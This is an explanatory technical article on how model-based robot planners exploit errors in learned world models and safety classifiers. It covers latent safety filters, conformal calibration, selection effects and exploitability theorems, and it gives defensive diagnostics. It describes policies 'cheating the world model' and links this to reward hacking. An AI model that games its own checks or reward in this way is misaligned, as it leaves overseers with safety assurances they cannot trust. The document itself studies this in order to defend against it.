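# How planners exploit errors in the learned safety labels of world models, and how to defend against it

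## How a planner uses a learned world model and learned safety labels

A planner chooses actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. To predict outcomes, it needs a model of its environment, but for many robot tasks nobody can write one by hand. For example, there is no convenient equation for how an open bag of sweets folds when a gripper pulls on it. Engineers therefore train a neural network, called a *world model*, on recorded experience. It encodes observations, usually camera images, and predicts how the environment will respond to actions. Safety rules are hard to write by hand too. A person can easily see that the sweets have spilled but would struggle to define a spill in terms of positions and forces, so engineers also train a classifier that gives each state a *safety label*, safe or unsafe.

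Both networks learn from limited data and make mistakes. A planner is unusually vulnerable to those mistakes because it searches many plans for the one with the highest predicted reward, and a plan may rank first because the model or the classifier is wrong about it. This is usually called *model exploitation*, which means that optimisation improves results in the learned model through the model's errors, so the improvement does not occur in reality.

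### From camera image to safety label

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the system with three functions. The encoder turns an observation into a *latent state* z, a vector that summarises what the world model has observed. The latent dynamics take z and an action a and return the next latent state z′. The classifier takes a latent state and returns a number whose sign is the safety label, with negative meaning unsafe. Control theorists call such a scoring function a *margin function*.

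Because the dynamics model outputs another latent state, it can take its own output as input and predict many steps ahead. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an agent that plans this way. Its reward model also takes the latent state as input, so PlaNet can compare thousands of action sequences at every time step without generating an image.

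The training data are logs of what a robot saw, what it did, and whether the result was acceptable. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model for a robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles. They used 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random motion, 150 in which the arm picked the bag up cleanly, and 150 in which it spilled. They labeled the failures in the images by hand. Their loss for training the safety classifier is zero for a safe image once its score exceeds a small constant δ, and for an unsafe image once its score is below −δ. As a result, only the sign of the score carries much information. A score of 0.9 does not mean the arm is three times as far from a spill as it is at 0.3, because the score does not measure distance.

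People labelled images of real events. During planning, the classifier labels latent states that the dynamics model predicts for action sequences nobody has executed, and no one has checked those labels.

### Verdict, cost and value

Papers in this field use several kinds of learned safety labels, which measure different things. The simplest kind classifies a single state as safe or unsafe. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) uses a learned function that labels each predicted state 0 or 1, and its planner sums these labels over the plan.

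A planner can add up the safety labels across a plan. Each step's label is then treated as a *cost*, a number assigned to unsafe behaviour, and the plan's total must stay within a budget. The cost can be 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, or it can be a graded quantity such as speed. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) uses both kinds. In its simulated car race, a step has a cost of 1 if any wheel skids, and the budget is zero, so a single predicted skid rules a plan out. In its running task, the limit applies to average speed, so slower running can make up for a brief sprint. A budget above zero allows some of the behaviour that incurs a cost, which is more suitable for wear on a motor than for collisions with people.

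A *safety value* is the worst margin a system will meet from a given state if it acts as safely as it can, so a negative value means that failure is already unavoidable. Nakamura and colleagues simulate a task in which an arm must lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one failed run, the classifier labeled only the final step, 28, as a failure, because only then were the red blocks lying flat. The safety value turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. A planner that predicts ten steps ahead and uses only the classifier's labels would detect no failure at step 14, because the blocks are not yet flat at step 24.

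### One planning cycle

Many planners of this kind use the cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences at random, keeps the best ones, and samples again near them. One cycle with safety labels runs as follows, with illustrative counts.

1. The encoder turns the latest observation into a latent state.
2. The planner draws 500 candidate action sequences from a normal distribution. In the first round the distribution has mean zero and unit variance, so the candidates are little better than flailing.
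3. The latent dynamics predict the states that each sequence would lead to. The reward model and the safety classifier score those states.
4. The planner discards every sequence with a predicted state labelled unsafe or, if it works with costs, every sequence whose total exceeds the budget.
5. Of the sequences that remain, it keeps the 50 with the highest predicted reward, known as the elites.
6. It refits the normal distribution to the elites and returns to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds it takes the mean of the distribution as its plan.
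7. The robot executes the first action only, takes a new observation, and the cycle begins again.

When too few candidates pass in step 4, Ma and colleagues keep the sequences with the lowest predicted cost, even though these exceed the budget. *LS3* (2021), a method for camera-guided robots, gives any trajectory that violates a constraint a large negative reward instead of discarding it. If the search finds no acceptable plan, LS3 multiplies one of its safety thresholds by 0.8 and tries again. Both designs relax the constraint when the search fails, and whoever builds such a planner has to decide whether the robot should stop instead.

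Step 6 can also cause a problem, because the mean of the elites is a new sequence that the classifier may not have checked. If half of the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean may run into it. The robust cross-entropy method avoids this problem by returning the sampled sequence with the highest reward. A builder who prefers the mean can run it through the model and the classifier before the robot moves.

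None of this allows for errors in the labels. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) points out that the constrained cross-entropy method does not account for errors in its cost estimates or in the world model.

Two other kinds of planner use the same labels in different ways. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient-based planning, which starts from one random action sequence and repeatedly uses the world model's derivatives to adjust it in the direction that most improves the predicted outcome. Policy training in imagination optimises in advance. An algorithm trains a policy, a function from states to actions, on rollouts predicted by the world model, and the robot then runs the finished policy without searching.

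### The latent safety filter

A system can also use the label after the search. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces any it rejects with a fallback action. The proposals can come from any source. Nakamura and colleagues tested one filter on actions from a person steering the arm by remote control and from policies trained to imitate people.

Their filter rests on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. Write ℓ(z) for the margin of a latent state and V(z) for its safety value. In the basic equation, V(z) is the smaller of two quantities: the margin now, and the best value that any available action can reach at the next step. Solving it exactly is hopeless for a latent state of several hundred numbers, so the researchers learn V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, using a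 discounted version:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

Here z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts for action a, E is the average over the model's possible predictions, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Discounting ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution.

Discounting can also give a state a positive value, which marks it as safe, when failure is unavoidable but far enough away. Suppose the robot will fail in n steps whatever it does, the failed state has margin −1 and stays failed, and every earlier state has margin 1. The equation then gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, the value is −0.8 one step before the failure but positive seven or more steps before it, although failure is just as certain there. With γ = 0.99, the value is positive from 69 steps away.

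At run time, the filter uses the world model to predict the state one step after the proposed action. It allows the action if V at that state exceeds a threshold ε. Otherwise, the robot takes the learned safety policy's action, which is expected to lead to the highest value. In theory ε could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.4 in their simulated block task and 0.3 on the real arm. They note that practitioners commonly leave such a margin for numerical error and delay.

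In the block task, violations fell from 36% to 20% of 50 runs, and successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. On hardware, a policy deliberately trained on bad grasps spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. A well-trained policy did equally well with and without the filter. The implementation has no formal safety guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong.

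Kim and colleagues also describe a filter that works without a learned value. It simulates a fixed number of steps of the proposed behaviour and switches to a prepared fallback plan if the highest failure probability across those steps exceeds a threshold. This filter is simpler to build, but it doesn't account for failures beyond the simulated steps.

### Wrong labels and wrong predictions

A *false-safe error* occurs when the system accepts an unsafe state, action or plan as safe, and a *false alarm* occurs when it rejects a safe one as unsafe. Moving a threshold generally makes one type of error less frequent and the other more frequent, and the two are rarely equally harmful.

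Nakamura and colleagues could count both kinds of error in a toy problem, a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, where exact calculation shows which states are safe. Their image-based safety value wrongly accepted 0.3% of all states and wrongly refused 2.1%. About 22% of the states were unsafe, so the filter accepted roughly 1.4% of the unsafe states and refused 2.7% of the safe ones. A comparison system with access to the car's true position accepted 5% of the unsafe states. The image-based version was a little more cautious and, on this measure, safer. These figures describe states spread evenly over the problem, but a planner does not visit states evenly.

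A false-safe error can arise even when the model predicts the right state, because the classifier can mislabel it. Kim and colleagues had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with the rule that the wax must not exceed 72°C. A colour camera barely shows temperature, so the label would be close to a guess even if the model predicted the next image perfectly. The filter that used only colour images failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera lifted it in time in every trial.

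In the other, the label is correct for the predicted state, but the action leads to a different state. The same researchers had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. Their classifier could recognise spilled rice, but the images didn't show what was inside the bottle, and the world model predicted that tilting it would spill nothing. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that then caused one. Relabelling images would not fix these errors, because they came from the world model's predictions.

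A safety value can contain errors from both the margin function and the predicted dynamics, since an algorithm computes it from both. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) note that a value function learned on an incorrect world model can inherit the model's errors and produce overconfident estimates. Model errors can also cause false alarms. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the toy car's world model on data with no right turns, the filter labeled a state unsafe whenever only a right turn would avoid the obstacle.

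Researchers had documented the exploitation of wrong predictions years before Nakamura and colleagues built their filter. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived. In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that made the model predict no fireballs at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy could make it vanish by moving the right way. Neither is possible in the real game. In a section titled "Cheating the World Model", Ha and Schmidhuber added that Schmidhuber's deterministic models of 1990 and 1991 were also easy to exploit wherever they were imperfect. The video-game model also predicted whether the player would die, much as a safety classifier would. Its prediction of survival was reasonable for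 a scene without fireballs, but the model had predicted the scene itself wrongly.

They also compared policies' scores inside the model with their scores in the actual game. With the randomness of the model's predictions set very low, policies averaged 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 inside the model but 193 in the game, where random play scored 210. The policies didn't need a special strategy to score this high in the model, because at this setting the predicted monsters never fired, whatever the player did. With considerably more randomness, the average score was 918 inside the model and 1,092 in the game.

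### Setting the threshold with held-out hazards

An engineer who picks a threshold such as 0.3 by judgment can't tell from that number how often the filter will let a dangerous action through. *Conformal calibration* instead uses held-out examples to set the threshold so that a stated error rate holds for new examples of the same kind.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, apply it to a filter that gives each proposed action a danger score. If the score reaches a threshold, the filter refuses the action and hands control to a backup policy. They call an action a hazard if the backup could not recover from it. To set the threshold, an engineer scores n hazards not used in training. For an error level δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest of these scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

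With 499 held-out hazards and an error level of 2%, k = 0.02 × 500 = 10, so the threshold is the 10th smallest danger score. If nothing distinguishes a new hazard from these 499, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 500 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the new hazard only if it scores below the threshold, which puts it among the 10 lowest, so the chance of accepting it is at most 10 in 500, or 2%. An error level of 2% requires at least 49 held-out hazards, and with exactly 49 the threshold is the lowest score.

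The argument doesn't assume that the classifier is good. The same bound holds for a poor one, though it typically refuses more safe actions.

The 2% is the share of hazards that the filter accepts, not the share of accepted actions that are hazards. If a planner proposes 100 hazards, at most 2 will get through on average, and if it proposes 900, up to 18 will. The 2% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For independent scores without ties, the true acceptance rate that a particular set of 499 produces has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points around the 2%. Mootz and colleagues add that refusing an action helps only if the backup policy keeps the system where it can recover.

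The calibration relies on *exchangeability*, the condition that nothing distinguishes the new hazard from the rest. Formally, every ordering of the scores, old and new together, must be equally probable. This holds if all the hazards are independent draws from one source and the engineer fixed the scoring rule before looking at them. Successive moments of one robot run are not exchangeable, because each depends on what came before. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which uses conformal calibration to set a limit on model uncertainty, therefore calibrates on whole trajectories. Exchangeability can also fail when the held-out hazards come from ordinary driving or handling and the new ones come from a planner that has searched for actions with low danger scores.

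## How search turns rare label errors into unsafe plans

A planner can choose an unsafe plan most of the time even if its safety classifier wrongly accepts only 2% of unsafe plans. The planner picks the accepted candidate with the highest predicted reward, so if unsafe plans tend to have higher predicted rewards, a wrongly accepted one is likely to be chosen. Unsafe plans are then more common among chosen plans than among all accepted plans, and this increase is called the *selection effect*.

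The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the selection effect from meeting an unfamiliar state. It also points out that a model whose confidence is accurate on average may be overconfident about the plans a planner selects. The idea is older than current world models. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) used the term "planner overfitting" for behaviour that an agent has optimised to exploit its model's errors.

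### A worked example with 300 plans

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A planner generates 300 candidate plans, 60 unsafe and 240 safe. The classifier accepts 2% of the unsafe plans and 90% of the safe ones, so on average it accepts 1.2 unsafe plans and 216 safe ones. A plan drawn at random from the accepted ones is unsafe with probability 1.2/217.2, or about 0.55%. An engineer who audited a random sample of accepted plans would find about one unsafe plan in 180 and might reasonably be satisfied.

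Now suppose every unsafe plan is a shortcut with a higher predicted reward than any safe plan, as when a delivery robot crosses a room faster by cutting close to a person than by going around. The planner then picks an unsafe plan whenever the classifier accepts at least one, even though the classifier also accepts 216 safe plans. If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that it rejects all 60 unsafe plans is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, so the planner picks an unsafe plan the other 70% of the time. That is about 127 times the rate for a random accepted plan with the same classifier.

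A planner that executes only the first action before planning again has some protection, since it may abandon the shortcut when it replans. This doesn't help if the first action leads to a state the robot cannot recover from, or if the classifier makes the same mistake again.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The 70% figure assumes independent errors, shortcuts that beat every safe plan, and 300 candidates. The table shows the effect of changing one of these assumptions at a time.

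| Change to the example | Chance that a random accepted plan is unsafe | Chance that the planner's choice is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.55% | 70% |
| Unsafe plans fall into six groups of ten, and each group shares one verdict | 0.53% | 11% |
| All 60 unsafe plans share one verdict | 0.43% | 2% |
| Only ten unsafe plans beat the safe ones on reward | 0.55% | 18% |
| Reward is unrelated to danger | 0.55% | 0.55% |
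| 30 candidates, 6 of them unsafe | 0.53% | 11% |
| 1,000 candidates, 200 of them unsafe | 0.55% | 98% |

Errors on similar plans are usually correlated. If a classifier fails to recognise a glass door, it will misjudge every plan that goes through the door. In the extreme case, the classifier gives all 60 unsafe plans in a scene the same label, accepting all of them in 2% of scenes and none in the rest. The planner then goes wrong only in those 2% of scenes, but it does so every time, even if it replans.

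Correlated errors can also make an iterative search such as the cross-entropy method more dangerous than the table shows. When a whole region of plans is wrongly accepted, the next round has many high-reward candidates there, and the search can move into the region even if the first sample contained only a few of them. The search can easily lose a single wrongly accepted plan from one round to the next if the plans around it are refused.

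When reward is unrelated to danger, the accepted plan with the highest reward is no more likely to be unsafe than any other accepted plan. But reward and danger are often related, because engineers tend to add safety constraints where reward alone would lead to unsafe behaviour.

As the number of candidates grows from 30 to 1,000, the planner's risk rises from 11% to 98%, while the result of a random audit stays almost the same. An engineer who uses a faster processor to search more plans can therefore make the robot less safe without changing the classifier. With 300 candidates and independent errors, reducing the risk to 2% would require a classifier that wrongly accepts only about one unsafe plan in 3,000.

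A more powerful search does not always exploit a model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested overestimated its return, but found no evidence that adding gradient-based optimisation to a sampling planner increased the overestimation. Direct evidence about safety is limited. Wang and colleagues found few experiments that measured both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans chosen from its predictions.

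### A limit on how far selection can mislead

The 300-plan example has only two verdicts, but planners also rank plans by graded scores. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) analyses a planner that samples action sequences, scores them with a reward model trained on human preferences, gives more weight to those with higher scores, and executes the first action of their weighted average. The theory is about rewards, not safety labels, but the selection works in the same way.

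For each candidate plan, let e be the learned score minus the true return, in the same units, and let σ be the standard deviation of e across the N candidates. Let wᵢ be the weight of plan i relative to equal weighting, so that wᵢ = 1 for every plan when there is no search. The quantity

s = √[(1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)²]

measures how far the search departs from treating all candidates alike. It is zero without search and √(N − 1) when the planner puts all its weight on one plan. Bakshi and Bose prove that the predicted gain over an average candidate can differ from the true gain by at most σs. No smaller bound holds for every possible error, because an error that overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight reaches the limit exactly.

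As a planner searches more candidates, the worst-case error grows much faster than the predicted benefit. With all the weight on the top plan, s is about 17 for 300 candidates and about 173 for 30,000. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top score's lead over the average, by the usual approximation, rises only from about 3.4 to 4.5 standard deviations. The larger search therefore gives a slightly better predicted result but a much weaker guarantee. The plan itself may be no worse, because typical errors are much smaller than the worst case.

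An error shared equally by all the candidates has σ = 0, so it cannot change which plan scores best. It can still matter for safety constraints, because if a model underestimates every plan's cost by the same amount, plans that exceed the budget can appear to meet it.

Bakshi and Bose also show when further search starts to lower the true return. If the weights grow exponentially with the score, searching harder raises the average true return of the selected plans as long as the learned score and the true return are positively correlated among the plans that currently have most of the weight. Once that correlation turns negative, searching harder lowers the true return. A scorer can therefore rank ordinary plans well but still misrank the plans that the search favours. In their experiments, harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, although the scorers still agreed with 75% to 97% of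 held-out labels.

### Why learned costs come out too low

Selection also happens during training. Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize reward while keeping its total cost within a budget. Many of these methods learn a cost value Q(s, a), an estimate of the total discounted cost that follows from taking action a in state s. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that these estimates tend to be too low and that this helps explain why agents break their constraints during training.

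When a policy exceeds its budget, a method in the style of Q-learning updates the cost value by looking for the cheapest next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[c + γ minₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here c is the cost just received, s′ is the next state, α is the step size and γ is the discount factor. Every estimate contains some noise ε. Even if the noise averages zero for each action, taking the minimum tends to select an action whose noise is negative, so E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q.

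Small errors can build up over repeated updates. Suppose every action has a cost of 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the true discounted total is 5. Each state has ten actions, and each update uses estimates of their values with fresh, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. The lowest of the ten estimates is on average about 0.15 too low. The update passes this shortfall back to the previous state, where taking another minimum adds to it. The estimate settles at about 3.6, which is 1.4 too low. With a budget of 4, the agent would appear to meet the constraint while exceeding it.

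Gao and colleagues checked for this bias in two established algorithms, constrained policy optimisation and PID Lagrangian. They found that the learned cost values were consistently lower than the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes in several environments. They explain that the policy tends to avoid an action whose cost it overestimates, so that error does not spread far. But it is more likely to take an action whose cost it underestimates, because the action looks like a safe way to earn reward.

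These agents learned by acting in the simulated task itself, so they observed the correct cost each time they incurred one. A policy trained inside a world model lacks this correction, because if the model predicts a low cost for a dangerous action, more training in the model will return the same low cost. The bias could therefore last longer in a world model, although Gao and colleagues did not test this.

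### When the fallback policy exploits the model too

The safety value in a latent safety filter has the same problem, except that it takes a maximum over actions instead of a minimum. If the world model wrongly predicts a harmless outcome for one dangerous action, the maximum will tend to pick that action.

Suppose a robot is in a state where all 20 available actions lead to failure, and the model has an independent 2% chance of mistaking each one for an escape. The model has a 33% chance of making this mistake at least once, which would give the state a positive safety value. The error can then spread to earlier states, because the algorithm calculates their values from the states they lead to.

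The fallback policy takes the action that gives the same maximum, so in this state it would choose the imaginary escape. A single model error can therefore inflate the value enough to stop the filter from intervening, and if the filter does intervene, the fallback action relies on the same error. Cao and Bansal warn that an optimistic world model can delay intervention when the robot needs it most.

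*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* describes a simulated car that has to avoid a circular region and a rectangular one, but the training data contain no examples of the car entering the rectangle. When an imagined sequence of actions took the car into the rectangle, the world model moved it straight to a safe position outside. The safety value uses the worst margin along the way, so a car cannot erase a failure by leaving the failure region. However, this protection only works if the classifier recognises the failure in the predicted state, and it had not been trained on this one. The paper reports that such jumps give overly optimistic safety values and that the resulting filters can miss even familiar kinds of failure.

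### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

A more accurate world model would reduce these errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies whether any imperfect model can rule out exploitation altogether in environments with a finite number of states and actions. It assumes that the reward function is correct and only the model's dynamics are wrong.

Let J(π) be the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average in the real environment, and let J′(π) be the corresponding prediction of the learned model. The model is exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

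J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

In other words, π is better in reality but π′ is better in the model, so an optimiser that compared them in the model would choose the wrong one. The definition depends on the order of the policies, not the size of the prediction error. A model that halved the value of every policy would not be exploitable, because it would keep them in the right order.

The paper sets aside two special cases: two sets of dynamics that are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all policies identically, and dynamics that are *trivial*, meaning they give every policy the same value. Outside these cases, exploitation is unavoidable on the set of all non-stationary policies, which can behave differently at different time steps.

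The proof relies on combining policies in different proportions. For example, suppose policy A is better than policy B in reality, but the model rates them equally. Mixing A with a small share of a policy that the model rates badly, and B with the same share of one it rates highly, makes the model rate the mixture containing B higher. If the share is small enough, the mixture containing A is still better in reality, so the model ranks the two mixtures in the wrong order.

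Many algorithms use only stationary policies, which follow the same rule at every time step. The paper proves that exploitation is still unavoidable if the policy set contains an *open set*. This means the policy set includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. If some small change to a policy in the open set raises its value in reality and lowers it in the model, the original and changed policies form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the paper shows that reality and the model must rank all the policies identically.

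The result still holds if the planner can choose only from nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. However, the theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists, not that the planner will choose the wrong member or that the mistake will be large. For instance, if every policy in the set is within 0.1 of the best real value, choosing the wrong one lowers the real value by at most 0.1.

### The link to reward hacking

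The definition follows work on reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues (2022), who called two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same dynamics. They also proved that hacking is unavoidable on policy sets that contain an open set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives both their result and its own from a single theorem about any two value functions.

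It also shows that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. For two policies whose ranking the model reverses, the difference in how often they take each action in each state of the real environment can serve as a new reward, which favours the policy that the original reward ranks lower. The reverse conversion is not always possible. For example, if the reward depends only on which button a robot presses, and each policy being compared presses each button with a fixed probability whatever the state, wrong dynamics cannot change the ranking of these policies, but a wrong reward can.

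The two problems also differ when the set of policies is finite. With a minor condition that the new paper adds, Skalse and colleagues' result guarantees that any such set has some imperfect but useful reward that cannot be hacked. There is no equivalent guarantee for dynamics. In the paper's counterexample, every model ranks three policies in the same order, so no imperfect model can rank them differently from reality. The counterexample disproves the general guarantee, but it does not demonstrate exploitation. A model might still rank a fixed list of 300 plans correctly, and the paper leaves open which conditions would ensure this.

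### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter in practice, so the paper also defines a weaker condition. A model is *ε-exploitable* if it reverses the order of two policies and the gap between them is larger than ε both in reality and in the model. A model can avoid this if it is accurate enough and the planner doesn't look too far ahead.

Let δ be the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any set of next states, across every state and action. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter to the planner. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε-exploitation is impossible as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

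H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The proof starts from a known limit on the model's error in estimating the value of any single policy. The model can reverse a pair with both gaps larger than ε only if its errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε. This cannot happen if the limit is ε or less.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends it to only 101 steps. The paper's simpler rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 and 100 steps in these examples. With a 100-step horizon and δ = 0.01, the theorem would rule out only reversals larger than about 50, when the highest possible total reward is 100. This supports an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues (2015) that planners should use a shorter horizon when data are scarce.

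The formula's limit cannot be lowered in general, because the paper constructs an example that reaches it. For a particular model, the limit can still be much higher than necessary. In two small examples with a ten-step horizon, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's limits were 8.79 and 8.52.

A builder would also struggle to measure δ, because it depends on the model's worst error for any state and action, including combinations that never appear in the data. If the model is certain of the wrong next state in even one case, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε. For most learned models, the formula is more useful for showing how quickly errors grow with the horizon than for choosing an exact setting.

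### What the theory leaves open about wrong labels

The exploitability results concern how a model ranks policies, while a safety constraint depends on whether a policy exceeds a limit. Suppose the cost budget is 1 and a model predicts costs of 0.8 and 0.9 for two plans whose true costs are 1.2 and 1.3. The model ranks the plans correctly, so this is not exploitation under the paper's definition, but the planner would accept both, and both would break the constraint. A model could also reverse the order of two safe policies, which would lose some reward without causing danger.

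The theory can cover wrong labels if the planner subtracts a penalty for each state labelled unsafe. A wrong label then becomes a wrong reward, and the general theorem about value functions applies. The theory does not directly cover a planner that discards every plan the classifier rejects. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, while the latent states of a world model are usually continuous. The paper leaves continuous and partially observed environments to future work.

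### Verifying a controller and synthesising one

An engineer can use safety labels to *verify* an existing controller by checking its predicted behaviour, or to *synthesise* a new one by searching for behaviour that the labels accept. The labels may be equally inaccurate in both cases, but only synthesis selects for their errors.

In the 300-plan example, suppose the planner ignores the classifier and proposes the plan with the highest reward, which is an unsafe shortcut. If a filter checks only this plan and switches to a backup policy when the classifier refuses it, the unsafe plan gets through 2% of the time. But if the planner responds to each refusal by proposing its next-best plan until one is accepted, it may try all 60 shortcuts before it reaches a safe plan. The chance that it ends up with an unsafe plan is then 70%.

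The first system can fail only if the classifier is wrong about one particular plan, whereas the second can fail if it is wrong about any one of 60. The first system is safer, but it switches to the backup policy 98% of the time in this situation, so the robot may never reach its goal.

The conformal guarantee that Mootz and colleagues use is better suited to verifying plans than to guiding the search for them, because it depends on exchangeability. Their planner chooses actions without using the filter's danger score, so its search does not favour hazards that the filter underrates. If a planner searched for low danger scores, it would favour those hazards, and the stated error rate would no longer be guaranteed.

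Verification is less reliable if the controller was selected in a way that favors exploiting label errors. For example, an engineer may check a finished policy with the same world model and safety classifier used to train it. The policy may have learned to exploit their mistakes, so passing the check would be weak evidence that it is safe. Wang and colleagues note that a world model's value as an evaluator depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. Testing many controllers and keeping one that passes can cause the same problem. If a team checks 20 unsafe controllers and the classifier wrongly accepts each with an independent probability of 2%, there is a 33% chance that at least one will pass.

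Some verification methods also search, but they look for situations in which the controller fails. This search tends to find false alarms because it selects situations that the model labels as failures, including safe ones that are labelled wrongly. An engineer can examine and dismiss these cases. The search may still miss a real failure that is wrongly labelled safe, but it does not favour such errors.

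A latent safety filter verifies each proposed action, but an algorithm synthesised its safety value and fallback policy inside the world model. The filter can therefore contain errors that were selected during its own training, even when the proposals come from a person using a remote control who isn't searching for errors in the labels.

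## Finding where the false-safe labels come from

When a plan that the planner accepted as safe fails on the robot, the error can have four sources. The training data may contain no examples of the hazard, or the world model may have predicted the wrong outcome. The latent state may lack the information needed to tell safe situations from unsafe ones. The safety label may also be noisy, and so sometimes wrong even in familiar situations. More labelled images help with only some of these problems, so an engineer should find the source before choosing a fix.

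One failed plan is often enough to narrow it down:

1. Search the training data for the hazard. If it contains almost no examples, collect some before testing anything else.
2. Run the classifier on the images recorded during the failure. If it labels them unsafe but labelled the predicted states safe, the world model predicted the wrong states.
3. If it labels the real images safe as well, train a new classifier on the same latent states with carefully checked labels. If the new classifier does little better than guessing, the latent state probably lacks the information.
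4. If the new classifier does well, suspect noise in the original labels.

These checks can mislead when a failure has more than one source. In step 2, a hidden cause, such as the rice inside an opaque bottle, also looks like wrong dynamics.

### Hazards missing from the training data

A common way to enforce a cost budget is to subtract the predicted cost, multiplied by a weight β, from the reward. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains teams of agents inside a world model this way, but adjusts β using the cost measured in real episodes. If the real cost is over budget, β goes up. This should correct for a model that underestimates cost, because β keeps rising until the policy changes.

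The paper also gives an example with two actions and a cost budget of zero, in which the policy never changes. The training data contained no instance of the unsafe event, so the model predicts no cost for either action.

| Action | Reward | Real cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The policy picks the action that maximizes reward minus β times predicted cost. This value is 0 for the safe action and 1 for the unsafe one, whatever β is. So each round, the policy picks the unsafe action, the real cost exceeds the budget by 1, and β rises by a fixed step. With a step of 0.1, β reaches 100 after 1,000 rounds, and the policy still picks the unsafe action.

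Suppose the model predicts a cost of 0.01 for the unsafe action, a hundredth of the true cost. The action's value is then 1 − 0.01β, and the policy switches to the safe action once β passes 100. Real feedback can make up for a severe underestimate, but it can't help when the model predicts the same cost for both actions. A stricter threshold can't help either, since it would accept both actions or refuse both.

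In a running system, this problem shows up as a penalty weight that keeps climbing while the measured cost stays over budget and the predicted cost stays near zero. Overall accuracy will not reveal it, because if one step in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that always predicts zero cost is right 99.9% of the time. Recall, the share of costly events that the model predicts as costly, is the useful measure. Shmueli and Shperberg point out that the relevant recall is on the states the policy actually visits.

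The example assumes that the cost model never changes. Their full method adds each real episode to the training data, so the first failures would normally start to correct the model. A builder who trains the model once from logs and then only tunes the penalty gets no such correction, and needs to add examples of the hazard, staging failures if necessary.

A very high penalty can also do harm when the model predicts cost. In a simulated battle between two teams of eight, Shmueli and Shperberg found that a fixed penalty weight of 1 gave an average cost of 1.75 and a win rate of 97%. With a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat, won no battles and incurred the maximum cost of 8, because the cost function adds cost for surviving units if any enemies remain.

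### Wrong dynamics or wrong margins

Even with the hazard in the data, a model can underestimate cost because it scores states wrongly or because it predicts the wrong states. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that these two errors account for the whole gap between real and predicted cost. Over H steps,

real cost − predicted cost = Σ γᵗ [B_c(t) + γ B_V(t)], summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

Here B_c(t) is the average error in the model's cost for the current state and action. B_V(t) is the average error that predicting the wrong next state causes in the remaining cost. Both are averages over the situations the real system visits, and errors of opposite sign cancel.

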